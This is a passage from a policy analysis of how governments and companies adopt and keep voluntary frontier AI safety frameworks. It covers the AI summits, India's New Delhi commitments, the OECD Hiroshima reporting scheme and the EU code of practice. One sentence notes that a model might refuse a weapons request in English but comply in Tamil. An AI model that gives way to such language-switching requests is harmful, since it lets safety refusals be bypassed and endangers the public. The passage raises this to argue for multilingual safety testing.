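A ban hurts a country's own users by taking a service away from them. But these governments wanted protection from one visible harm, and they mostly relied on bans, investigations and the threat of prosecution. xAI had already signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework for severe risks, but neither dealt with this problem. The episode is strong evidence that host governments will act against a harm they can see, but much weaker evidence that they want a voluntary framework.

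Britain is a better example of spending on tests. In 2023 its government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Britain uses American models, so it was partly paying, as a host country, to examine foreign products. It was also about to hold the first AI summit, and the money helped it promote its approach abroad.

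Purchasing terms are less common. In June 2026 Japan issued a guideline on government purchases of generative AI. Schwab and colleagues cite it as an example of a rule about the evidence a supplier must produce, wherever it built the model. The guideline is not legally binding, but if ministries turned down suppliers that failed to produce this evidence, that would be a strong sign of demand. Customers' requests are harder to observe because companies usually negotiate in private.

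### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits show what governments asked of developers from year to year. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was a closed meeting. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a conversation about the existential risks of frontier AI. The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept the focus on severe risks.

The change became obvious in Paris in February 2025. The French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit and focused on economic opportunity. The US Vice President, J. D. Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. According to CEPA, they objected that the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security.

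India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It admitted 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Its declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. The United States endorsed it, although White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings takes the endorsement as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation.

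The G7 countries moved in the same direction. In 2023 their Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct that included tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves, but Kraus notes that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI doesn't contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

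Kraus attributes much, but not all, of this to the change of government in Washington. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. By then it had a national developer to protect, Mistral, which had raised €105 million that June. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French digital minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company. The Brookings analysis adds a reason from the host side, which is that much of the world wants a share of AI and fears that costs, regulation or unsuitable products will shut it out.

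So the summits had begun to move away from severe risks a year before India held one. The New Delhi summit still addressed safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented an international scientific report on AI risks, and fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a network for safety research suited to developing countries. But governments did not make severe risks the subject of the new company pledge.

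### What India asked for

On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

Under the first commitment, companies study how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form by the next summit, which Switzerland will hold in Geneva in 2027. This is meant to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, companies improve their tests of how well AI works in different languages, cultures and local settings. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework.

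The terms are loose. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that companies keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and evaluation methods, and that governments will work with them on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for languages that developers have neglected. If India pays for its share of that work, it will have met both parts of the definition, asking and bearing a cost.

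There are good reasons to think India wanted the second commitment. At the summit, Sarvam launched a model that works in 22 Indian languages, and the conglomerate Reliance promised AI services in the same number. Foreign developers also have something to gain from better products for Indian users. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India had become Anthropic's second-largest market. Anthropic was also opening an office in Bengaluru and announced work with three local organisations on evaluations relevant to India.

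Neither commitment deals with severe risks. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, found that they did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

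### Did Indian demand sustain the framework or replace it?

India arguably helped to sustain the Seoul framework by keeping the leading developers in the habit of making promises to governments and giving them another reason to use the Hiroshima reporting system. Language tests could also reveal dangerous weaknesses. If a model refuses to help make a weapon when asked in English but agrees when asked in Tamil, a developer that tests only in English won't find out. However, the stated aim of the second commitment is to make AI work better for more people, so companies could fulfil it by testing translation and farming advice without ever trying a dangerous request.

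The case for replacement is that governments get one prominent chance every year or so to press developers publicly. They used it in Seoul to ask for policies on severe risks, and in New Delhi to ask for usage data and language tests. Some Seoul signatories had still not published the frameworks they promised, and nothing in the new commitments requires them to.

India replaced severe risks with other topics on the summit's agenda, but the companies' existing policies still covered them. OpenAI and Anthropic kept revising their policies during 2026, and Indian demand seems to have done little to encourage or discourage those revisions. Indian demand produced a second framework with different contents alongside the first, after the governments behind the first had mostly stopped promoting it. This matters for any plan that relies on local demand to keep a framework in use, because a host may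 have strong demand for something the originator isn't offering.

The commitments India initiated in New Delhi could run into the same trouble. CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* notes that the summit's initiatives are voluntary and mostly at an early stage, and warns that the needs of developing countries could drop off the agenda when Switzerland takes over as host. Companies may keep testing in Hindi because they have many Hindi-speaking customers, but that commercial incentive is weak for languages with few paying users.

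### Why a framework might lapse without local demand

The argument that frameworks depend on host-country demand has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Following a framework has recurring costs.
2. The originator's push is temporary.
3. Once the push ends, only local benefits can cover those costs.
4. A framework without local demand therefore lapses.

The first premise is true of most conduct that reduces risk. Developers need to test each new model and pay people to interpret the results, and continuous monitoring of the kind OpenAI used for Astra takes extra computing power. Leaving a policy on a website costs almost nothing, though, so if the argument is right, developers will stop this conduct but may keep the policy published.

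Good evidence supports the second premise. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the G7's code of conduct drew heavily on promises American companies had made to that administration. The next administration criticised "vague" codes of conduct that it thought promoted cultural agendas. Companies can lose interest as well. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies signed an accord to protect elections from deceptive AI content. Kraus reports that it expired at the end of that year and that nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it.

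But officials with a budget and a mandate may keep pushing a framework for years after the politicians who started it have turned to other subjects. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, still runs the Hiroshima reporting framework. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the framework was updated in May 2026, although the G7 leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima process in their texts the following month.

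The third premise is the weakest because it leaves out customers in other countries. A simple model makes room for them.

### A simple model

Suppose a firm in a host country is considering a foreign safety framework. It adopts the framework if

s + dB + x ≥ k + r

and continues with it after outside support ends if

dB + x ≥ r

Here s is temporary outside support, such as a grant, free training or a diplomatic favour. B is what the firm would gain if every relevant local party asked for the framework, and d is the share of those parties that asks. The benefit from foreign markets is x. The firm pays the set-up cost k once and the recurring cost r every year. It looks only one year ahead.

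Suppose B is 10, x is 1, k is 3 and r is 4, all invented numbers in millions of dollars, and a foreign government offers support worth 5 in the first year. If a fifth of local parties ask for the framework, dB is 2. The firm adopts the framework because the benefits are 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and the costs are 3 + 4 = 7. In the second year the firm stops using it, because without the support the benefits fall to 2 + 1 = 3, while the recurring cost is still 4.

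With the other numbers unchanged, the outcome depends on how many local parties ask:

| Share who ask (d) | First year, with support | After support ends |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Does not adopt | Nothing to continue |
| From 0.1 to below 0.3 | Adopts | Stops |
| From 0.3 to below 0.6 | Adopts, but would not have done so without support | Continues |
| 0.6 or more | Adopts, and would have done so anyway | Continues |

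Outside support makes a lasting difference only in the third row, where local demand is strong enough to cover the running costs but not the set-up cost as well. A higher set-up cost widens this range of demand, provided the support is large enough to cover it. Promoters might therefore do more lasting good by funding something expensive to create and cheap to maintain, such as a set of test questions in Swahili, than by funding a year of continuous monitoring.

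The result can also differ between measures. Suppose half of the local parties ask for language tests and one in twenty asks for tests of severe risks, with the same costs and potential benefit. After support ends, the firm keeps the language tests, which bring in 5 + 1 = 6 against a cost of 4, but drops the severe-risk tests, which bring in only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. New Delhi seems to resemble this case, although nobody has measured d there.

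A firm's third choice is to keep its framework document but stop doing the work it describes. If that cuts r from 4 to 0.2, almost any benefit justifies keeping the document. Customers who can't tell a tested model from an untested one may go on rewarding the firm. Demand from people who never check can therefore lead firms to keep a framework without following it.

Among other simplifications, the model treats all local parties as equal, though one government contract may be worth more than thousands of small customers. It also keeps d fixed, though training courses or a disaster can raise it. Chatham House thinks a durable system for governing AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the burden of coordinating. On that view, d could stay low for years and then rise very quickly, perhaps after the firm has dismissed its testers.

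### Foreign markets can take the place of local demand

The inequality for continuing includes x as well as dB, so a firm can keep a framework that nobody in its own country wants. In the example, if x rises from 1 to 4, the firm continues even when d is zero. A developer in a country with little interest in AI safety might keep a framework to retain its European customers. The third premise is therefore false as stated and has to include benefits from abroad. Older voluntary regimes provide better evidence than AI on how well export markets can sustain voluntary frameworks.

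This correction makes local demand less necessary, but foreign customers pay for what matters to them. A European bank might ask a Kenyan supplier for cybersecurity tests, but it has no reason to ask how the product performs in Kikuyu or whether Kenyan hospitals can report its failures. Foreign markets also do little to support a framework that a host regulator has adopted, because the regulator has no exports to protect and, though it may care about exporters' interests, it answers to people at home.

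### Some safeguards travel without local demand

Model-level measures apply wherever the model is used and need no action in the host country. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can generate them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles long before the model reaches most users. If the developer does this well, it also protects people in countries that never asked for protection.

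This is a serious objection, because frontier frameworks address severe risks largely through measures applied to the model itself. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, securing its weights and training it to refuse harmful requests all depend on the developer. A host country can benefit from these measures without contributing anything, and its demand may make no difference to whether developers keep them.

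The protection is less secure when a developer can vary a safeguard by country, as xAI did with Grok. A developer can also weaken a safeguard everywhere at once. A country that has relied on the safeguard without doing anything to secure it may not notice the change, and probably has no arrangement for objecting.

Deployment-level measures, such as reporting incidents or checking that a hospital's staff understand a system's limits, depend on the host country because someone there has to do the work or make the developer do it. A well-trained model may cause fewer incidents, but the host still needs a way to report those that occur. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied impose no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents.

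The argument that local demand is needed is therefore strong for deployment-level measures and for safeguards that a developer can switch off country by country. The tests and refusals at the centre of the Seoul commitments depend far more on the developer and its home country, so the argument is weak for them. India's commitments fit this pattern fairly well, because language tests need local knowledge and usage data is most useful to the government of the country it describes.

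### Leicht, Hodes, and Okolo and Raji on where demand comes from

Leicht thinks safety advocates in middle powers should work on what their countries already want. He thinks attempts to influence American developers from abroad have mostly failed and will become harder. He expects developers to call on the US government for help if a European rule becomes a real burden. He also thinks these attempts do harm, because a government under economic and military pressure will stop listening to people who want it to use its scarce influence for the benefit of the whole world. He recommends work on defences against misuse, protecting workers and public finances from economic disruption, and national AI strategies.

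In terms of the model, Leicht is telling advocates to choose measures with a large local benefit. Schwab and colleagues find that most of the rules middle powers have already made concern the use of AI, which is roughly what Leicht wants. But if every host country follows his advice, no one outside the home countries will be asking for safer development. Leicht accepts this because he believes host countries had no influence over development anyway. He told Perrigo that there was no "forcing function" for a global conversation, since so few countries build these systems. His view is too strong if large markets can still affect how developers train their models, as the EU hopes to do.

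Hodes, the founder of AI Safety Connect, thinks there is already plenty of demand. He points out that major jurisdictions reacted to Grok within days, and blames the poor result on the lack of a system for coordinating. He proposes a network of national AI safety institutes that would exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses borders. Governments would also sign agreements to notify one another, with a minimum response that every member could carry out under its existing laws.

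Grok is a favourable case for him because anyone could see the images and almost everyone condemned them. If a model gives useful advice to someone planning a biological attack, the harm may not be visible until it is too late, so the quick reaction to Grok is weak evidence of demand for tests before release. Still, his account shows a limit of local demand, since Indonesia could ban Grok at home but could do nothing for people elsewhere. In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, Hodes asks whether the summits are building anything durable. Schwab and colleagues summarise his expectation as "convergence through practice", in which voluntary promises gradually become shared assessments and market expectations that work much like regulation.

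Okolo and Raji raise a different complaint, that Western governments and companies write most AI governance frameworks and often push aside the priorities of the Global Majority. This is their term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They want these countries to help create agreements from the start, instead of being invited to sign once others have finished the draft.

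Okolo and Raji describe four groups of risks in the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies, and system-level risks include bias and poor data protection. Structural risks cover unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI, while risks to African values include misinformation and the loss of native knowledge. They do not list biological weapons or loss of control. A government with these priorities might show little interest in a frontier safety framework because it disagrees about which dangers come first, rather than out of ignorance or indifference.

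Okolo and Raji recommend that these countries train officials, build regional centres in cities such as Nairobi and Jakarta, and fund research and the work of carrying out the rules. Such spending would be much better evidence of demand than another declaration. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund. Signing required little of these governments, and the fund would mostly support new companies and infrastructure, so the declaration is evidence of demand for AI itself. African governments would probably be more willing to pay for a safety framework they wrote themselves than for an imported one, but it might contain very little about the severe risks that the Seoul commitments were meant to address.

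## Why firms adopt a foreign framework and keep to it

Companies usually have narrower reasons than governments for adopting a foreign safety framework. A company weighs what it will gain against the cost of the work, and it may wonder whether a competitor could get the same gain for less. The G7's Hiroshima scheme is useful for studying this choice because no law requires companies to join, companies in dozens of countries are eligible, and the dates of their reports are public.

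### The Hiroshima code and its reporting scheme

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. By the end of that year, its members had agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks, securing systems and marking AI-generated content. It provided no way to tell whether a company followed it, so the G7 asked the OECD to develop one. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process reporting* records that 20 organisations from 10 countries tried out a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024. The reporting scheme opened in February 2025.

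Each organisation answered 39 questions, mostly in its own words, and the OECD published the answers in full. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must report at least every 12 months and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't check whether the answers are right. They may delist an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, or that turns out to have acted differently from what it reported.

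Governments have backed the Hiroshima AI Process much more readily than companies have. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the American AI policy non-profit CAIDP, counts 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group of supporting governments by March 2026. Only 25 organisations had reported by that May. The eligibility rules explain a little of this gap, since *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the rules shut out organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. But companies from most member countries were free to report and few did, and joining the Friends Group doesn't commit a government to make them.

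### What a company can gain

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven Japanese and four American. Most interviewees had written their company's answers themselves. Because all 11 organisations had chosen to report, the interviews are better evidence of why firms take part than of why others don't.

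Some firms wanted a better reputation and wrote their reports for shareholders, consumers or students looking for jobs. This only works if those people notice. Several interviewees said that the scheme was poorly understood even inside their own companies. When Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people who work on or study AI, about half had heard of the scheme but didn't know it in detail, and the general public presumably knows far less. One of Ema's interviewees thought that institutional investors could become a strong driving force if they came to value the reports.

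Companies that sell to other businesses had a more practical use for a report, since it could answer many customers' questions at once. Those customers' engineers and compliance officers want to know how a supplier tests its models and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that reporting can help a company compete. But the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* notes that such companies often already share this information privately with their clients. A client that can get the information under contract has little reason to insist on a public report, which will probably contain less detail.

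Government procurement could be a stronger incentive, since a ministry can make a report a condition of bidding. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large corporate users count a good report in a supplier's favour, which suggests this was not yet common practice in January 2026. Japan has come fairly close. According to the OECD, a guideline on buying generative AI that the Japanese government approved in May 2025 drew on the outcomes of the Hiroshima process, though that still falls short of giving bidders credit for filing a report.

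Reporting may also make it easier to comply with the law. Interviewees hoped that one set of answers would eventually serve several countries' rules. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Ségerie and Salter describe how CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the second version of the questionnaire with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. It found that 80% of the questions covered topics that are also in the EU rules, and that 58% of those had strong or partial alignment with them. About 46% of all the questions therefore aligned at least partly, so a company could reuse much of its work but would have to adapt or add to it for the rest. This mainly helps companies that have already done their European paperwork, since they can file a Hiroshima report with little extra work. The OECD warns that a Hiroshima report doesn't count as compliance with any other framework.

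Some of the earliest participants cared a lot about influencing later rules. *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (Tokyo College, 2026) describes a meeting in Tokyo in November 2025 at which Miho Naganuma of NEC, a Japanese technology company that had joined the pilot in 2024, spoke about the scheme. She said that it was highly likely to match future Japanese policy, and that industry needed a say while officials were still designing it. Influence is a good reason to join early but a rather poor one to continue, because a company can have that say without ever filing a report. Seventeen organisations helped to develop the questionnaire, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them had answered it by November 2025. Meta and Mistral AI were among those that helped but did not report.

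Fear of regulation is harder to observe, because few companies will say that they volunteered in order to avoid a law. Ema's interviewees spoke of showing that they were ready for future oversight, which might mean they were preparing for rules or hoping to soften them. Business at OECD, which represents companies to the OECD, supports the questionnaire as a voluntary exercise, while CAIDP wants the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. If American companies had reported mainly out of fear of their federal government, they would probably have stopped once it turned against AI regulation. But five of the seven American organisations that used the first questionnaire have also completed the second. They may have had European or Californian law in mind instead.

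Answering the questions also had an internal benefit that companies hadn't necessarily expected, because staff from the legal, technical and security departments had to agree on who was responsible for what. Naohiro Furukawa, who had handled AI governance alone at the Japanese company ABEJA since 2020, told the Tokyo meeting that some questions had made him notice things he had overlooked. This modestly improves safety practice, probably most the first time a company answers the questions.

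### What it costs

The main burden of a Hiroshima report is staff time, which varied widely among the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed. Some could mostly rearrange what they had already published, while others had to collect new information. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed. They also had to report in English, and Furukawa found terms such as "unreasonable risk" hard to interpret.

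These costs fall most heavily on small companies, so most participants are large. Of the 24 organisations that had reported by November 2025, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. Some of the smallest used the report partly as an advertisement. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, for example, described how it would advise clients, which is useful to know but isn't evidence about an AI developer's safeguards.

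Disclosure can also hurt a firm, since a frank report can expose weaknesses that a competitor has kept quiet about. Bogen and colleagues found that the companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detailed answers than their resources allowed, and referred readers to documents written for other purposes. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports in June 2025, several objected strongly because they feared that a ranking would make companies less willing to take part.

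A company can file a Hiroshima report without holding back a model, so reporting causes almost no delay. A frontier safety framework is much more demanding if the company takes it seriously. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, which a questionnaire about procedures would never require. A long list of reporting companies would therefore be poor evidence that companies accept the most demanding part of a safety framework.

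### Voluntary clubs and free riders

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed a theory of voluntary clubs to explain why companies join environmental programmes that require more than the law does. They set it out at length in *Voluntary Programs* (2009). A company that pollutes less benefits everyone nearby, but it can't charge them for cleaner air, and customers can't easily see what it has done. A voluntary programme gives members a label that customers and regulators recognise. One member's use of the label doesn't leave less for the others, and the programme can deny it to outsiders, which makes the label what economists call a club good.

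For its label to mean something, the club needs rules that require some effort from members. Very strict rules will keep most companies out, so the club may remain unknown, while very lax rules will attract many members but give them a label that nobody values. The club also has to stop members from using the label without following the rules. Potoski and Prakash identify three ways to do this: outside audits, public disclosure of what members do, and penalties for breaking the rules.

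Companies can be tempted to cheat, as an invented example shows. A club of 20 companies has a label worth €10 million a year to each member if all 20 do what they promise, and proportionately less if some do not. The work costs each company €4 million, but writing a convincing report without doing it costs only €1 million. If everyone is honest, each company gains €6 million. If one cheats, the label's value to each member falls to €9.5 million, and the cheat gains €8.5 million. The other members face the same temptation, but if they all cheat, the label is worth nothing and each loses €1 million.

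Audits can deter cheating. If the club expels every member it catches cheating, and expelled members lose the whole value of the label, cheating is unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeds about 26%. The club could also rely on customers to spot cheats from members' reports, but only if the reports are detailed enough to show who is cheating.

The Hiroshima scheme has disclosure and a power to delist, but no audits. Its disclosure is also weaker than it looks. According to Bogen and colleagues, most organisations did not clearly separate measures they had carried out from those they were planning or trying out, and very few gave figures such as error rates. Many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. A company would therefore find it hard to stand out for strong safeguards and would run little risk of embarrassment over weak ones.

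In club theory, the objection to ranking therefore has two possible explanations. Weaker members benefit from a reputation they share with stronger ones, and would lose it if outsiders could tell them apart. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* notes that participants also argued that a ranking could penalise honesty, which is plausible too while nobody checks the answers. A company that admitted a failed test would rank below one that had never run it. An audit would help with both problems, although Ema and colleagues would prefer audits to take place outside the scheme.

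Some AI companies may have been free riding on an American pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined all 16 companies that made commitments to the Biden administration and found clear disparities between the first seven signatories and the rest. The later signatories may have wanted the credit without the work, but they may also have had fewer staff or less practice in publishing what they did.

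Attracting companies may be a more pressing problem for the Hiroshima scheme than free riding. It had only 25 members after more than a year. A company gains little by cheating to obtain a label that few customers know about, and the OECD says that listing isn't an endorsement.

### Why so many of the first reporters were Japanese

Seven of the 17 organisations in CAIDP's list of the first wave were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Customer demand is unlikely to explain their participation, because they committed before there were any reports for customers to read. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names the same seven among the 13 companies that had committed to take part when the scheme opened.

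The cost of reporting doesn't explain it either. If anything, the need to write in English should have put Japanese companies off.

Government encouragement fits the evidence much better. Japan had started the process during its G7 presidency, and its officials kept promoting it at home and abroad. NEC gave the "strong involvement" of Japanese officials as a reason to expect that the scheme would shape domestic policy. That expectation was reasonable, since *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), which two Japanese ministries publish for companies, has a section on the Hiroshima principles. Japan's AI law of May 2025 also gives weight to transparency. A Hiroshima report doesn't amount to compliance with that law, but Ema told the Tokyo meeting that preparing one could help a company decide what it might need to disclose. She added that a mention on the communications ministry's website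 could itself be an incentive.

At the same meeting, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to that ministry, said that the growing number of Japanese participants had won praise at an OECD meeting in Paris. Companies that deal with a ministry regularly may well want to help it earn such praise, though no one has measured how much this influenced their decisions to participate.

Individuals and practical help also mattered. ABEJA joined because Ema invited it. Her laboratory led production of a Japanese-language handbook, with a worksheet that companies can pass between departments. The handbook came out in late November 2025, after ABEJA and Hitachi had become the eighth and ninth Japanese organisations to report, so it can't explain the original surge. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications later wrote its own guide. According to the ministry's summary, *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*, the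 guide includes translations of the questions, explanations of their purpose and an analysis of how earlier participants answered them.

Japan has many large technology and telecommunications companies with staff to spare for this work, but that alone probably doesn't explain its participation. Britain, France and Italy have many such companies too, and no organisation from any of those three countries reported in 2025.

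France's G7 presidency in 2026 was close to a test of whether holding the presidency increases reporting from the host country. The OECD launched the second version of the questionnaire at a business event in Paris that May, and ten French organisations have since reported. Italy is a partial counterexample. It held the presidency in 2024, when the OECD developed the questionnaire with help from two Italian companies, iGenius and Leonardo, but no Italian organisation has reported. Italy's presidency had ended by the time the scheme opened, so its government had less occasion to recruit companies. A presidency seems to help most when a government uses it to ask companies for reports.

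The Japanese share is weaker evidence about the spread of foreign frameworks than it first appears. Japan started the Hiroshima process and is one of its home countries, so NEC and SoftBank were supporting their own government's initiative. Organisations from outside the G7 had no such reason to take part, and only five of them reported in the first round: Infosys in India, Milestone in Denmark, ai21 in Israel, MGOIT in Romania and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

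### Version 2.0 and the second round

Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. Practices varied widely with the organisation's size and business. Larger technology companies had more advanced ways of evaluating models and paid more attention to society-wide risks, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks for identifying AI-generated content. Participants generally thought the exercise worthwhile but asked for clearer guidance, a simpler form and separate questions for different kinds of organisation.

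Version 2.0 of the OECD's Hiroshima framework, launched on 28 May 2026, gave firms much of what they wanted. It replaced some of the free text with tick boxes and let model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI concentrate on the questions relevant to them. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said in Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* that the changes were meant to attract smaller companies with fewer resources. The French trade magazine called the first year's total of 25 modest.

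By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public table contained 35 reports under the new version. The figures below include an unnamed American entry as Google's, which it appears to be.

| Country | Reported under version 1 | Of these, reported again | New under version 2.0 | Total under version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
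| Canada | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All others | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 19 | 35 |

Sixteen of the 25 early reporters submitted a second report, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The nine that did not were ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American education and research service. However, ABEJA, Amazon and Milestone had first reported in October or November 2025, so they were only weeks late, and TELUS Digital's parent company did report again. Amazon, ABEJA, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank had all pledged in May to complete the new version.

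Of the 16 companies that filed again, 14 did so more than 12 months after their first report, missing the scheme's annual deadline. The OECD was rewriting the form for part of that time, which is a fair excuse, but the delays show how loosely the deadline is applied. The old reports from the nine companies that had not filed again were still in the table at the end of November.

The OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0, but only 20 had done so six months later. Capgemini, Mistral AI and Zalando were among those that had not. More may follow, because the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis.

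The growth came almost entirely from inside the G7. Organisations from other countries filed five reports under the first version and five under the second, and three of the first five organisations reported again. One of the three, Infosys, sells to customers worldwide, so foreign markets may be enough to keep it reporting, as in the adopt-or-continue model described earlier. There is no sign yet that the simpler form has created demand in countries whose governments only joined the Friends Group.

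The new format makes it easier to count how many organisations claim to follow a given practice, but does little to show whether the practice works. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, points out that version 2.0 doesn't ask organisations which AI risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could describe its whole risk management process without naming a single risk. Of the 100 companies in the study's sample, 71 reported some kind of safeguard, but they rarely connected it to a specific risk. Many companies will therefore probably leave this information out unless somebody asks for it.

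### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the underlying law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required companies that place general-purpose models on the European market to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Heavier duties, such as evaluating models and reporting serious incidents, apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations.

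The Act states these duties in general terms. The code, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, turns them into specific measures in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about what it is doing.

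This gives companies a reason to sign besides improving their reputation. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller European companies. Some had signed with little enthusiasm. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said he remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Mistral agreed to sign in the same month that it joined other European companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act.

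Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint is serious for a voluntary code meant to explain a law, because a signatory might take on obligations that a court would never have imposed. But Meta still had to obey the Act, and by refusing to sign it gave up the simplest way to prove that it did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories.

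xAI's choice suggests that safety tests were not what it minded most. Companies that already had a frontier safety framework, as Meta and xAI did, had done some of the work for that chapter. The copyright chapter touched on the data they use to train their models, which is commercially sensitive and the subject of expensive lawsuits.

For the first year the Commission had no power to fine these companies. Its AI Office said it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith and would help them finish. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, requiring a company to reduce a risk, and restricting a model or withdrawing it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's 2024 revenue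 was about $164 billion, so its maximum fine based on that year would be nearly $5 billion. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The code stayed voluntary. Signing it doesn't protect a company from a fine, although the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount. In club theory's terms, a public authority can now do the checking that the Hiroshima scheme leaves to readers, and can impose a far heavier penalty than removing a logo from a website.

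Most of the big developers signed the code a year before any fine was possible, so they were responding to the enforcement they expected and to the benefits of a good relationship with the regulator. But if Leicht is right that delays and fragile enforcement have weakened the Act, companies have less reason to follow the code's more expensive measures, even if they never withdraw their signatures.

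## What a host government must be able to do

The European Commission can now demand documents from a developer, test its model and fine it. Few other host governments could do any of this. A government may badly want a safety framework and still be unable to use it, because nobody on its staff can judge a developer's test results or because it has no legal power to act on them.

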